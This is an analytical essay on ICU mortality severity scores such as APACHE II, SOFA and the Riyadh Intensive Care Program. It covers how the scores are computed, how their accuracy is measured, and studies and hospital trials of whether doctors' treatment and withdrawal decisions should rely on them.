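# ICU severity scores and what they show about deferring to algorithms in life-and-death decisions

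## How a severity score turns a patient into a probability of death

A severity score is a number of points that rises with a hospital patient's risk of death. Staff or a computer calculate it from the patient's measurements, age and illnesses, and a formula can then convert the points into a probability of death. Intensive care units have used these scores since the early 1980s, mostly to compare hospitals and do research. Some doctors and officials have also wanted to use them to decide which individual patients to admit, which to treat first when beds run short, and when to stop life support.

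An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients with failing organs, using machines such as ventilators for the lungs and dialysis machines for the kidneys. It also monitors stable patients who might suddenly need that support. *The Use of Intensive Care* (Knaus, Draper and Wagner, 1983) describes how quickly these units spread through the United States after the early 1960s. By 1981, 95 percent of American acute-care hospitals had one, and intensive care made up an estimated fifth of all hospital charges.

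Death in an ICU often follows an agreement between doctors and family not to attempt resuscitation if the heart stops, which they may reach when organs keep failing despite treatment. *Trends from the United States with end of life decisions* (Teres, 1993) describes this agreement as often the first step in a negotiation that can end with the withdrawal of the ventilator and other support. Knaus and colleagues reported that 40 to 70 percent of deaths in two large American university units came only after a decision against resuscitation. Those figures are more than four decades old and come from two hospitals, so they illustrate the pattern but not today's rate. Somebody had to judge that each of these patients would not recover, and a probability of death bears directly on that judgment.

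### Why doctors built APACHE

APACHE stands for Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation. William Knaus and his colleagues at George Washington University began work on it in 1978. Wagner and Draper's *Acute physiology and chronic health evaluation (APACHE II) and Medicare reimbursement* says the aim was to describe groups of ICU patients and evaluate their care. Diagnoses alone were not enough to do this. Patients the team scored at a community hospital averaged 7 points, compared with 16 at their own university hospital, although the two units reported similar diagnoses. Anyone comparing the units' raw death rates would have mistaken the university hospital's sicker patients for worse care.

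In an interview that accompanies MDCalc's *APACHE II Score*, an online calculator, Knaus recalled that the alternatives in the 1970s were hospital billing categories, which reflected finance more than illness, and single blood tests with a cut-off. He said that "drawing thresholds is a losing method" when the underlying measure is continuous.

Cost was the other motive. Knaus and colleagues estimated in 1983 that about a quarter of ICU treatment in large units went to patients who were either too well to need it or too sick to benefit. At their own hospital, they identified 74 patients with both a severe acute illness and a disabling chronic one. These patients made up 4 percent of admissions but received 8 percent of the treatment effort, and 92 percent were dead six months after leaving the hospital.

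The 1983 paper shows that the makers of APACHE already hoped for better selection of individual patients, but they set a high bar for withholding treatment. They wrote that a 10 percent chance of survival would not be low enough to justify it. Reviewers often write that the early scores served only groups. Vincent and Moreno (2010), for instance, state in *Clinical review* that the original prediction scores "were not designed for individual prognostication." This is a fair description of how the formulas came about, but it leaves out the hope expressed in 1983.

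### One patient, from measurements to a percentage

The original APACHE of 1981 used 34 measurements. Experienced ICU clinicians chose them and decided how many points to give each abnormality. Knaus and colleagues then cut the list to 12 in *APACHE II* (1985), which drew on 5,815 admissions at 13 American hospitals. The scorer takes the worst value of each measurement in the first 24 hours and gives it more points the further it lies from normal in either direction. Most measurements add at most 4 points, but a deep coma can add 12. Age adds up to 6 points and severe chronic illness up to 5, for a maximum score of 71.

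Take an invented patient, a woman of 60 who has not had surgery and whose lungs have filled with fluid for some reason other than heart failure. The scoring sheet that Wagner and Draper printed gives her these points:

| Item | Worst value in the first 24 hours | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 39.2 °C | 3 |
| Mean arterial pressure | 65 mm Hg | 2 |
| Heart rate | 120 per minute | 2 |
| Breathing rate | 30 per minute | 1 |
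| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood (breathing under 50% oxygen) | 58 mm Hg | 3 |
| White blood cells | 17,000 per mm³ | 1 |
| Blood acidity, sodium, potassium, creatinine, hematocrit | all in the normal range | 0 |
| Consciousness (Glasgow Coma Score) | 15 out of 15 | 0 |
| Age | 60 | 3 |
| Severe chronic illness | none | 0 |
| **Total** | | **15** |

The 1985 equation turns the 15 points into a risk. Write R for the probability that she dies in the hospital. Then R/(1 − R) is the odds of death, and the equation gives the natural logarithm of those odds:

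ln(R/(1 − R)) = −3.517 + 0.146 × points + 0.603 (only after emergency surgery) + a weight for the diagnosis

Her diagnosis carries a weight of −0.251, so the sum is −3.517 + 2.190 + 0 − 0.251 = −1.578. Raising e to that power gives odds of 0.206, and 0.206 divided by 1.206 gives R = 0.17, an estimated 17 percent risk of dying in the hospital. *Scoring Systems in ICU* (Yan, 2009), a tutorial for Hong Kong specialists, works through a 15-point patient with this diagnosis and gets the same figure. The calculators from ClinCalc and MSD Manuals use the same constants.

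Using the logarithm of the odds lets the scorer add up any number of contributions and still end with a probability between 0 and 1. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 1.16. Ten extra points multiply them by 4.3, which would raise this woman's probability of death from 17 percent to 47 percent.

The diagnosis can matter as much as the physiology. Under the weights listed in CCMDB's *APACHE II*, a sheet from a critical care database, a patient with 15 points after a drug overdose (weight −3.353) has about a 1 percent risk of death. The risk is 39 percent for a patient with the same score whose lungs are failing because of a tumor (weight +0.891). Tables that convert points directly to mortality leave out this difference. MSD Manuals' *APACHE II Scoring System and Mortality Estimates*, for example, gives 24 percent for every non-surgical patient with 15 to 19 points.

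Clinicians decided how many points APACHE II gives for a fever or low blood pressure, and a statistical fit to recorded outcomes linked those points to deaths. Wagner and Draper called the core of the system "the systematic application of clinical judgement." A doctor who adopts an APACHE II estimate therefore relies partly on the judgment of a committee of earlier doctors. The weights also had limits, and ClinCalc reports that the developers left 785 heart bypass patients out of the analysis because surgery and anesthesia raised their scores, although only 1.5 percent of them died.

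### The other scores

APACHE III (1991) was based on 17,440 admissions, and APACHE IV (2006) on more than 100,000, with 116 diagnostic categories compared with 50 in APACHE II. Neither displaced APACHE II. In *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care*, Liberski, Czajka and colleagues (2026) say this is partly because the company that owned APACHE III kept the full equation secret. Knaus says APACHE II lasted because it fits on one side of a sheet of paper. A colleague who fell ill on a trek found it taped to the wall of a hospital in Kuala Lumpur that had hardly any equipment.

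The main rivals, the Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS) and the Mortality Probability Model (MPM), also estimate a patient's risk of death. SAPS began in France in 1984, and its second version doesn't require a diagnosis. MPM consists mostly of yes-or-no questions, and staff can complete one version at admission. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), from the mid-1990s, is meant to track the course of an illness. It grades six organ systems from 0 to 4, and staff can repeat it every day. Its designers warned against using it to estimate an individual patient's risk of death, but pandemic planners later included it in triage rules. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) revised it to cover current forms of organ support in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*.

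### How good is a prediction?

"Accurate" can mean several things here, and a good deal of confusion about scores comes from running them together. Suppose a model sorts forty invented patients into three levels of risk, and everyone receives full treatment:

| Predicted risk of death | Patients | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| **All** | **40** | **16** | **24** |

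*Calibration* is the agreement between the predicted risk and the share of patients who die. It is perfect in this table, where nine of the ten patients with a predicted risk of 90 percent died, as did five of the ten at 50 percent and two of the twenty at 10 percent.

*Discrimination* is how well the model ranks patients who die above patients who survive. It is usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The forty patients give 16 × 24 = 384 such pairs, and the model scores 332 out of 384, for an AUC of 0.86. This happens to nearly match the 0.863 that ClinCalc reports for APACHE II. The developers obtained that figure on the same patients they used to build the model, which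 tends to inflate the AUC.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If every prediction in the table is halved, to 45, 25 and 5 percent, the ranking stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.86. But the model now predicts that 45 percent of patients will die in a group where 90 percent do. Real scores tend to fail in this way in new populations, where, according to Vincent and Moreno, calibration nearly always worsens while discrimination hardly changes. *Data for validation and adjustment of APACHE II score* provides an example from patients whose hearts could no longer pump enough blood and who received a small pump inserted through a blood vessel. APACHE II predicted that 76 percent of the 126 men in the study would die, and 56 percent did.

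The remaining measures require a cut-off because they treat the prediction as a yes or a no. Suppose a doctor reads 90 percent or higher as "will die" and anything lower as "will live." *Sensitivity* is the share of deaths that this rule predicts, here 9 of 16, or 56 percent. *Specificity* is the share of survivors who the rule predicts will live, here 23 of 24, or 96 percent. The other survivor is a *false prediction of death*, a patient who survived although the model or doctor predicted death. Lowering the cut-off to 50 percent raises the number of deaths correctly predicted from 9 to 14, but it also raises the number of false predictions of death from one to six.

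The rate of such an error depends on the denominator. One false prediction of death is 4 percent of the survivors but 10 percent of the patients who the rule predicted would die. Both figures are correct, but a specificity of 96 percent sounds safer than one wrong prediction in ten. The second figure matters more for a decision to stop treatment because it describes the patients about whom the doctor would be deciding.

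### Does a group probability say anything about one patient?

The American physician George Thibault illustrated the best-known objection in *Prognosis and Clinical Predictive Models for Critically Ill Patients* (1997). He imagined a model that predicts 50 percent mortality for 100 ICU patients. Fifty die, so the prediction is exactly right for the group. But if someone had used the model to name the fifty who would die, every name could have been wrong, even with the total correct.

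The arithmetic in Thibault's example is correct. The example shows that predicting the right number of deaths is too weak a test for a tool that will guide individual decisions, but not that such a tool carries no information about individuals. If the model gives all 100 patients the same 50 percent risk of death, it does not rank them, its AUC is 0.5, and anyone who uses it to list who will live and who will die is guessing. If the model does rank the patients and every name is wrong, it gave every survivor a higher risk than every patient who died, and its AUC is 0. A model with an AUC near 0.86 in the patients at hand cannot fail that badly.

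A group probability is informative about an individual patient, although people who deny this usually have a real worry. The woman with 15 points will either leave the hospital alive or die there, and the 17 percent describes how strongly the known facts about her point toward death. She is in more danger than the man in the next bed with 15 points after an overdose, and the evidence for that comes entirely from other patients. So does the evidence that a drug or an operation will help her. A doctor who sets the score aside and relies on experience is also drawing on a group, the patients that the doctor happens to remember.

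The worry is better founded at the highest predicted risks, where decisions to stop treatment would fall. Thibault pointed out that few patients have a predicted risk above 90 percent, so calibration is most doubtful in that range. Suppose thirty patients fall in the highest band and all of them die. By the usual 95 percent standard, the true survival rate could still be almost 10 percent, which is about the chance that Knaus and colleagues thought too high to justify withholding treatment. Ruling out a survival rate above 1 percent would take about 300 such patients with no survivors. Thibault doubted that anyone could ever afford a large enough database. That objection is weaker now, since the teams behind SOFA-2 worked with records of more than three million patients. But a larger database does not help if treatment has improved since the records were made, and Knaus warns that old databases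 misstate present outcomes. Some of the recorded deaths also followed a decision to stop treatment.

The objection is also right that the score leaves out information. An APACHE II estimate gives the risk when only the items on the sheet are known, and the doctor at the bedside usually knows more. In the example above, adding the diagnosis moved a 15-point patient from 1 percent to 39 percent, and facts outside the formula may change the true risk just as much. The most obvious omission is what happens after the first 24 hours, the only period the equation uses. The question of stopping treatment often comes up days later, after the patient has or has not responded. Vincent and Moreno cite a study of 352 patients in which mortality was at least 50 percent when the SOFA score rose over the first 48 hours and 27 percent when it fell, whatever the starting score.

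Recalculating the APACHE score on the later day does not solve the problem. Teres reports a study of withdrawal decisions in which patients' APACHE scores were not markedly high when doctors recommended taking them off the ventilator. The doctors relied on factors such as long-lasting infection or cancer that had spread. Treatment had also corrected whatever it could, which lowers the score even of a patient who is dying.

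Two scores of similar quality can also disagree about the same person. SOFA-2 has an AUC of 0.79 for death in the ICU and the original SOFA has 0.77, so they rank patients by risk nearly equally well. Yet Liberski and colleagues report that in one large cohort, only 49 percent of patients kept the same total under SOFA-2, while 40 percent scored lower and 11 percent higher. These changes matter little to a researcher comparing two hospitals, but they could matter a great deal to a patient one point from a cut-off.

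These formulas estimate a patient's risk of dying before leaving the hospital, which is only part of what patients and families want to know. Liberski and colleagues note that common scores in Polish ICUs reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.84 for death in the unit but only 0.66 to 0.71 for death after discharge. Even a reliable probability doesn't determine what doctors should do. In the table of forty, treating all ten patients with a 90 percent risk of death saves one life and prolongs nine deaths. Thibault observed that someone planning for a whole society might accept errors that a family deciding for one person would not.

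### What professional bodies advise

The makers of the scores disagreed about using them for individual patients. The developers of APACHE III proposed it as an aid in deciding when to withdraw life support. Teres, who had helped build the rival MPM, answered in 1993 that doctors should view the idea "with skepticism" and that objective scores generally did not apply to end-of-life decisions for individuals. He had a competing interest, but he said the same of his own model.

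In December 1993 a European consensus conference in Paris put the question to a jury, which published its conclusions the following year. Knaus and Teres were among the invited experts. The jury valued severity scores for predicting mortality in groups and for clinical trials, but gave them little or no role in decisions about individual patients because they relied on first-day data and had low sensitivity. Low sensitivity is an odd reason, since it means that a score misses many patients who will die, and those patients continue to receive treatment. The error to fear in stopping treatment is a false prediction of death, and a score can miss half of all deaths while making very few false predictions of death.

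American advice is similar. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *ICU Admission, Discharge, and Triage Guidelines* (2016), a framework for hospital policies, suggests not using scores alone to set a patient's level of care or to move a patient to a lower one, because they are "not accurate in predicting individual mortality" (as reproduced by Guideline Central). That reason is too sweeping, as explained above, but the advice does not depend on it. In March 2026 the society added separate guidance for shortages, *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults* (Nates, Sicoutris and Jayaprakash, 2026), which aims to replace expert opinion with evidence when there are too few ICU beds for everyone who qualifies.

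The most recent European statement is close to the American one. Polish guidance, as Liberski and colleagues summarize it, recommends APACHE and SAPS for assessing patients at admission but treats the results as advisory, never as the sole basis for admission. They conclude in their own October 2026 review that estimates should inform discussion among staff, patients and families but should not alone determine how intensively to treat or when to withdraw treatment. Thibault had compared the scores to any other diagnostic test, to be read alongside the full clinical picture and the patient's wishes. That comparison allows for using the scores at the bedside, but the doctor still has to decide how far an estimate of 95 percent should shift a judgment that was already leaning one way.

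## Two studies that showed doctors the odds, in France and Britain

Around 1990, researchers in France and Britain tested whether giving doctors survival estimates as part of their daily work changed how they treated patients. The French doctors who accepted the estimates made slightly more decisions to stop trying to prolong a patient's life. The British doctors did not measurably change how often they recorded a decision to limit treatment, but they used fewer intensive measures on the patients with the worst predictions.

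### France: counting the failing organs

The French estimates used a simpler calculation than APACHE, based on how many of a patient's organ systems had failed and for how long. Knaus, Draper and colleagues (1985), in *Prognosis in acute organ-system failure*, had defined failure for five organ systems and followed 5,677 ICU admissions at 13 hospitals. Nearly half the patients developed at least one failure. When a single failure lasted more than a day, the hospital death rate was close to 40 percent among medical patients and in most groups of surgical patients.

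Rauss, Knaus and colleagues (1990), in *Prognosis for Recovery from Multiple Organ System Failure*, checked the American estimates against 2,405 admissions at 27 French hospitals. Outcomes in the two countries were similar. Sixty percent of patients with two organ failures lasting more than a day died, as did over 90 percent of those with three or more. Failure of the nervous system alone had an especially poor outlook, but otherwise it made little difference which organs had failed.

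This method is better than APACHE II for decisions about stopping treatment, because staff can repeat the count every morning and the estimate worsens if the patient does not respond. Rauss and colleagues thought the figures were precise enough to provide "objectively defined opportunities to review future treatment plans" for individual patients.

The same team tested that idea in *Do Objective Estimates of Chances for Survival Influence Decisions to Withhold or Withdraw Treatment?* (Knaus, Rauss and colleagues, 1990). They planned to give doctors in 25 French ICUs daily survival estimates for patients with several failing organs, based on outcomes from an earlier control period. Seventeen units took part, and their decisions for comfort care, which relieves symptoms without trying to prolong life, rose by 14 between the two periods. The whole increase was among patients with three or more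 failing organs. The other eight units showed no change.

This is roughly what one would expect if the estimates had an effect. Doctors changed treatment only in units that received the estimates, and only for patients whose risk of death was above 90 percent. They did not measurably change it for patients with a 60 percent risk. Based on these estimates, full treatment would have saved about one of 14 patients above 90 percent, and perhaps none if the doctors picked out the sickest. A comparison of death rates could not have detected a loss that small.

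The evidence for cause and effect is still weak, mainly because the units chose whether to take part. Doctors who want a survival estimate every morning may already be rethinking how long to continue treatment, and they might have chosen comfort care more often even without the estimates. Comparison with the eight other units helps to rule out a change across all of French intensive care, but not one confined to the kind of unit that volunteers. Doctors in those eight units had not necessarily considered the numbers and rejected them, since a unit might decline because it is short of staff.

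The numbers are also small. Fourteen decisions across 17 units is less than one per unit, and a single new senior doctor could account for several of them. If the eight other units were of similar size and had changed at the same rate, they would have made only about seven more decisions, a difference that ordinary variation between periods could easily hide. Knaus and colleagues reported a statistically significant change, but a test that treats every patient as independent overstates the evidence when doctors in the same unit tend to act alike.

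Another possibility is that the doctors changed what they wrote down more than what they did. France had no guidelines on limiting life support at the time, and still had none when Ferrand, Robert and colleagues surveyed 113 of the country's 220 ICUs about a decade later. In that survey, 53 percent of deaths followed a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment. Without an agreed procedure, a doctor may gradually reduce treatment without announcing a decision. A daily estimate gives that doctor an occasion to discuss the patient and state a plan, so recorded decisions could rise even if patients received much the same care.

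### Britain: predictions after severe head injury

Patients with severe head injuries are often younger and healthier than other ICU patients, and many who survive have lasting brain damage, so researchers predict disability as well as death. The *Systematic review of prognostic models in traumatic brain injury* counts death, a vegetative state and severe disability as unfavorable outcomes. It also cites a survey in which only 37 percent of doctors thought they judged these patients' prospects accurately, which suggests that many would have been open to help with these predictions.

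*Early indicators of prognosis in severe traumatic brain injury* (Chesnut, Ghajar and colleagues, 2000) reviewed the main warning signs of a poor outcome for a guideline. The version on the Brain Trauma Foundation's page, *Early Indicators of Prognosis in Severe TBI*, covers deep coma, older age, pupils that do not react to light, low blood pressure and certain abnormalities on a brain scan. The guideline's standard for a sign was that at least 70 percent of patients with it do badly, so up to three in ten may do better than the sign suggests. Under the guideline, staff should also wait until sedatives have worn off before using a coma score for prognosis, since a sedated patient can look like one with a damaged brain.

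A computer can combine several such signs into one prediction. In *Does Prediction of Outcome Alter Patient Management?*, Murray, Teasdale and colleagues (1993) studied 1,025 people with severe head injury in four British neurosurgical units before, during and after a period when the units received these computer predictions.

The use of specified intensive measures fell by 39 percent in patients with the worst predictions and rose in those with good predictions. Recorded decisions to limit treatment did not measurably change, and neither did length of stay or outcome for the patients as a whole.

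These results are better evidence than the French ones that predictions influenced doctors, although this study was not randomized either. If doctors had simply become less keen on intensive treatment during those years, its use should have fallen in both groups. Instead, it rose in one group and fell in the other, in line with the predictions for each. Doctors might have begun to match treatment to prognosis more closely for some other reason, but that change would have had to coincide with the arrival of the computer.

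Later accounts can make the study sound gentler than it was. The systematic review correctly reports that the predictions led to a higher use of resources in patients with a better prognosis, but it leaves out the patients who received less.

### Influence with and without a recorded decision

In France, the estimates influenced explicit decisions for comfort care. Each such decision has a date and usually a doctor's name and a reason. The family can ask about it, a colleague can object, and the hospital can later count how many followed a bleak estimate.

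In Britain, the influence appeared only in what the staff did. Suppose a man arrives in a coma and the computer predicts that he has a very poor chance. The surgeon might normally insert a probe to monitor the pressure inside his skull, but doesn't this time. Nobody has decided to let him die, and he stays in the same bed for about as long as he otherwise would. His notes may not show that the prediction mattered, because doctors rarely record why they skipped an optional procedure. The surgeon may not even realize that the prediction affected the decision.

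In the British units, the change appeared only in a comparison of the treatment given to patients with good and bad predictions, before and after the computer arrived. Orders to limit treatment showed no effect. A hospital checking whether its doctors were following a score would probably look at those orders first, and might have concluded that the doctors were ignoring the predictions. The French study compared decisions, so it could have missed a similar change. It found no change in decisions for patients with two failing organs, but it did not show whether doctors treated these patients less intensively.

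When an estimate influences care without being recorded, nobody has clearly taken responsibility for the change. Doctors may not be concealing anything, since they make hundreds of small choices for each ICU patient and requiring them to justify every one would be unworkable. A doctor who signs an order for comfort care can at least explain why an estimate of 95 percent was convincing. It's much harder to ask for that explanation when the effect is that one patient in several did not get a monitor.

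### Better targeting or unacknowledged withdrawal?

One can read the British result as good medicine. Intensive measures are unpleasant, risky and expensive, and if doctors know which patients can benefit, they should concentrate treatment on them. The increase in treatment for patients with good predictions supports this reading, because doctors who were only giving up on hopeless cases would have had no reason to treat others more.

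Some earlier research also suggested that the patients with poor predictions had lost little. *Assessment of a technological package using a predictive tool* describes a way to test a treatment without a trial. Researchers predict the outcomes of patients who received the treatment from those of similar patients who did not. If the number of deaths matches the prediction, the treatment apparently made no difference. The paper reports this result for specific methods of treating severe head injury.

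This argument has two problems. If the measures help nobody, giving fewer of them to patients with bad predictions makes sense, but giving more to patients with good predictions is wasteful. The targeting explanation works only if the measures help some patients and not others, which a finding of no average effect does not show. The comparison could also hide a real benefit, because doctors tend to give extra treatment to patients who look worse than their measurements suggest. If those patients then do only as well as predicted, the treatment may have helped them.

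*Head injuries in four British neurosurgical centres* provides weak evidence the other way. Murray, Teasdale and colleagues compared 988 patients admitted between 1986 and 1988. Edinburgh and Southampton used more pressure monitoring, ventilation and osmotic diuretics (drugs that draw water out of a swollen brain) than Glasgow and Liverpool. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of living independently six months later were 1.43 times as high in Edinburgh and Southampton (95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98).

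If 30 of every 100 patients regain their independence in the less intensive units, an odds ratio of 1.43 would raise the number to about 38, with an interval of 31 to 46. If the same ratio applied to patients with only a 5 percent chance of independence, intensive treatment would raise that chance to about 7 percent. Some families would want even that small gain. The researchers called the evidence weak, and the units may have differed in many other ways. Still, these figures make it hard to be confident that the 39 percent reduction was harmless.

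The more worrying interpretation is that the doctors were withdrawing treatment without acknowledging it. They may have accepted that a patient was going to die and done less, avoiding a formal decision and a painful conversation with the family. The number of recorded decisions did not change, which fits this interpretation.

But the length of stay fits it less well. If doctors had largely abandoned these patients, many would have died sooner and left the unit earlier, although an average for all patients could hide shorter stays in one group. Also, after the 39 percent fall, doctors still used more than half as many of these measures as before, even for patients with the worst predictions.

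It also matters which measures the surgeons dropped. Leaving out a pressure monitor is a judgment about whether the information would be useful, while leaving a patient off a ventilator may decide whether that patient lives. It would be misleading to call the first choice withdrawal of life support or the second targeting. The overall pattern in the British study fits a mixture of targeting and withdrawal, and the same doctor could have done both.

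### What the unchanged outcomes can exclude

Overall outcomes did not change. That does not settle the matter, but a study of 1,025 people would probably have shown it if the predictions had caused doctors to let large numbers of patients die who would otherwise have recovered.

The study could have missed a smaller effect. If, for illustration, the patients were divided equally among the three periods, with about 340 in each, and roughly 60 percent survived, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference in survival between two periods would be about 7 percentage points either way. The predictions could therefore have caused around twenty additional deaths while they were in use without producing a statistically significant difference.

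The patients of most concern would also have very little effect on the total. In this invented example, the predictions do serious harm to one group and some good to another:

| Prediction | Patients in each period | Survivors without predictions | Survivors with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 70 | 7 | 4 |
| Uncertain | 170 | 110 | 110 |
| Good | 100 | 90 | 93 |
| **All** | **340** | **207** | **207** |

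Three of the seven patients who would have survived despite a poor prediction have died. Overall survival is unchanged because three more patients with good predictions survived. Even without those extra survivors, overall survival would have fallen by less than one percentage point, far too little for a study of this size to detect.

A wrong prediction is most dangerous for these patients, since each of the seven could have been wrongly predicted to die. To find out whether reduced treatment harmed such patients, researchers would have to compare outcomes among a great many people with equally poor predictions, because so few survive under any treatment. The lack of an overall change shows only that any net effect was not very large, so it is equally weak evidence that better targeting helped anyone.

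### Giving doctors the same patient on paper

Rubenfeld notes in *Hippocrates in the ICU* that a larger American trial of survival forecasts had no measurable effect. He also describes a questionnaire that Cook and colleagues published in 1995. Questionnaires avoid some of the difficulties described above because every doctor can respond to an identical patient. This one gave critical care clinicians written cases and five options, from comfort measures alone to full treatment with dialysis if necessary. In many of the cases, equal numbers of clinicians chose options at opposite ends of the scale, even though the description included an APACHE prediction of survival.

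So an estimate does not come close to determining what doctors do. Two people can read the same number and reach opposite conclusions, perhaps because they disagree about what chance of survival is worth pursuing or what the patient would want. But the clinicians saw a prediction with each case, so we cannot tell from their disagreement how much the predictions influenced them, and they might have disagreed even more without them.

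To measure that influence, researchers would have to give different clinicians different numbers for the same patient. They could, for example, randomly assign clinicians to read either an optimistic or a pessimistic forecast with the same written case. Randomization would address the main weakness of the French study, because clinicians who like forecasts would be equally likely to end up in either group. It would not address the problem that the British study exposed, because a questionnaire asks doctors to state a decision. A doctor who would never choose to limit treatment on a questionnaire might still not bother with the pressure monitor during a night shift.

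## Guy's Hospital, 1994: a program to identify patients who would die

In August 1994, David Bihari, the director of intensive care at Guy's Hospital in London, said on BBC television that budget cuts would force him to use a computer program to help decide whose treatment to stop. The Riyadh Intensive Care Program either predicted that a patient would die or made no prediction, unlike the estimates French and British doctors had tried a few years earlier, which gave a probability of death. Researchers in several hospitals tested the program and found that the share of patients who survived after it predicted their death ranged from none to one in five.

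### From daily scores to a prediction of death

The surgeon René Chang and his colleagues built the program at the Riyadh Armed Forces Hospital in Saudi Arabia. In *Predicting outcome among intensive care unit patients using computerised trend analysis* (1988), Chang, Jacobs and Lee argued that APACHE II was unsuitable for predicting an individual patient's outcome. APACHE II uses data from the first day alone and requires doctors to name a single main diagnosis, which is hardest when several organs are failing. The Riyadh program dropped the diagnosis and scored each patient again every day.

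Staff first worked out the patient's APACHE II points from that day's measurements. The program then raised the total according to how many organ systems had failed and for how long:

organ failure score = APACHE II score × (1 + coefficient)

The coefficient was one tenth of the death rate that Knaus and colleagues had found in patients with the same number of failures for the same number of days. For one failure on its first day, the death rate was 22 percent and the coefficient was 0.022. The largest coefficient was 0.100, so the correction never added more than a tenth to the score.

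The program then compared the result with fixed limits:

| Day in the ICU | Organ failure score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First | Above 35 | Will die |
| Second | Between 31 and 35 on the first day, and no more than 2.5 points lower now | Will die |
| Any later day | Above 27, after rising more than 2.5 points since the day before | Will die |
| Any later day | Above 35, after a gradual rise | Will die |
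| Any | Anything else | No prediction |

A hypothetical man has 24 APACHE II points and one organ that has been failing for two days, so his organ failure score is 24 × 1.031 = 24.7. The next day he has 27 points and three failing organs, and his score is 27 × 1.080 = 29.2. The program predicts that he will die because his score has risen by more than 2.5 points and is now above 27. Without the correction for organ failure, his score would have been exactly 27, and the program would have made no prediction.

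The program made two exceptions. An operation or a serious complication of treatment can raise the score temporarily, so the program treated the day of either event as a new first day and waited. It also disregarded the first two days for patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that causes alarming measurements but usually responds quickly to treatment.

### The error rate in more patients and other hospitals

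Chang and colleagues used data from 100 patients to set the program's limits so that it predicted death for none of the survivors among them. They then tested the program on the next 210 patients without letting the predictions influence treatment. It predicted 37 of the 72 deaths and made no false predictions of death. A first-day APACHE II score above 35 would have identified only seven of those deaths.

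The researchers used the "rule of three" to estimate the long-term risk of a false prediction at 1.4 percent. Under this rule, if something has not happened in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. But they divided by all 210 patients, although the program had predicted death for only 37. The chance that a patient survives despite a prediction of death has to be calculated from those 37, which gives an upper limit of about 8 percent (3/37).

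Chang and Bihari (1994), in *Outcome prediction for the individual patient in the ICU*, reported a validation in 831 patients whose doctors did not see the predictions. The program predicted 109 deaths, again with no errors. Because there were more patients, the highest true error rate compatible with the results fell to about 2.7 percent.

The first false predictions in a large series came from a teaching hospital in Wales. Jacobs, Arnold and colleagues (1992), in *The Riyadh Intensive Care Program applied to a mortality analysis*, ran the program on the records of 1,155 patients, and three of those it predicted would die survived. The program identified only 14.8 percent of the 209 deaths, or about 31, so three of roughly 34 predictions of death were false. The errors came late in the series, and Jacobs and colleagues thought a change in the unit's antibiotic policy might explain them.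 If so, patients who would once have died were now surviving, and the program's limits, fixed years earlier, could not account for the change.

*Identification of futility in intensive-care* (Atkinson, 1994) reported on 3,600 patients at Guy's. The program predicted that 137 would die, but six survived. Two of the six died later, and the other four were alive with a good quality of life. The error rate for predictions of death was therefore 4.4 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 9 percent. The true rate may be higher, because doctors had probably stopped treating some of the 131 who died, and those deaths would count as correct predictions.

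The full program did worst in Glasgow, where Hope and Plenderleith (1995), in *The Riyadh-Intensive-Care-Program mortality prediction algorithm*, found that 24 of the 119 patients it predicted would die recovered well enough to go home. The overall false-positive rate they reported, 5.2 percent, looks much better because it is a share of all survivors. They concluded that the errors ruled out using the program in decisions about patients.

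| Study | Patients | Predictions of death | False predictions | Error rate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, Riyadh | 210 | 37 | 0 | 0% (up to 8%) |
| Chang and Bihari, larger validation | 831 | 109 | 0 | 0% (up to 2.7%) |
| Jacobs and colleagues, Wales | 1,155 | about 34 | 3 | 9% (2–24%) |
| Atkinson, Guy's | 3,600 | 137 | 6 | 4.4% (2–9%) |
| Hope and Plenderleith, Glasgow | 617 | 119 | 24 | 20% (13–29%) |

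The difference between the error rates at Guy's and in the larger validation could be due to chance, since a true rate of about 2.5 percent fits both results. Chance can't plausibly explain the higher rate in Glasgow, because the whole range for Glasgow is above the range for Guy's.

An earlier version of the program, which lacked the organ failure correction, did even worse outside Riyadh, where it had predicted 26 deaths without an error. Rogers and Fuller (1994), in *Use of daily Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) II scores*, applied its rules to 3,350 admissions at four university-affiliated ICUs. Of the patients who met the first-day rule for death, 31 percent survived, as did 38 percent of those who met the second-day rule and 52 percent of those whose scores had jumped. When they tightened the limits enough to avoid false predictions, the rules missed too many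 deaths to be useful.

Chang and colleagues had seen that the program's error rate in Riyadh might not hold at other hospitals. None of their patients with a first-day APACHE II score above 35 had survived, compared with 16 percent in Knaus's American data. They suspected that their scoring of consciousness was unusually cautious, because they gave patients who were hard to assess the benefit of the doubt. Coma adds so many points that a unit that scored sedated patients as comatose would push many of them over the program's limits. The team advised every hospital to validate the program for at least a year and expected that many would need higher limits.

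The rule for sudden rises was especially unreliable. A temperature of 39.2 °C adds three points by itself, so a patient with 26 points who then developed such a fever would be predicted to die unless an exception applied. Hope and Plenderleith found that most of the false predictions in Glasgow came from the trend rules, while the first-day rule did about as well as an ordinary APACHE II score.

### Was the program more accurate than the staff?

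Doctors also make false predictions of death, and Chang's group compared their predictions with the program's in a study of 227 patients published in 1989. According to Turner's Cape Town medical thesis, *Outcome prediction in intensive care with special reference to cardiac surgery*, between 7.7 and 16.7 percent of the doctors' and nurses' predictions of death were false, compared with none of the program's. Chang and Bihari give a slightly higher range for the staff, 11 to 17 percent.

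This result favors the program, but less than it seems. If the program predicted death as often as it did in the larger validation, it predicted only about 30 deaths among the 227 patients. No errors in 30 predictions is compatible with a true error rate of 10 percent, which is higher than the lowest figure for the staff. Chang also had an interest in the outcome, since he owned the program's copyright and it was on sale.

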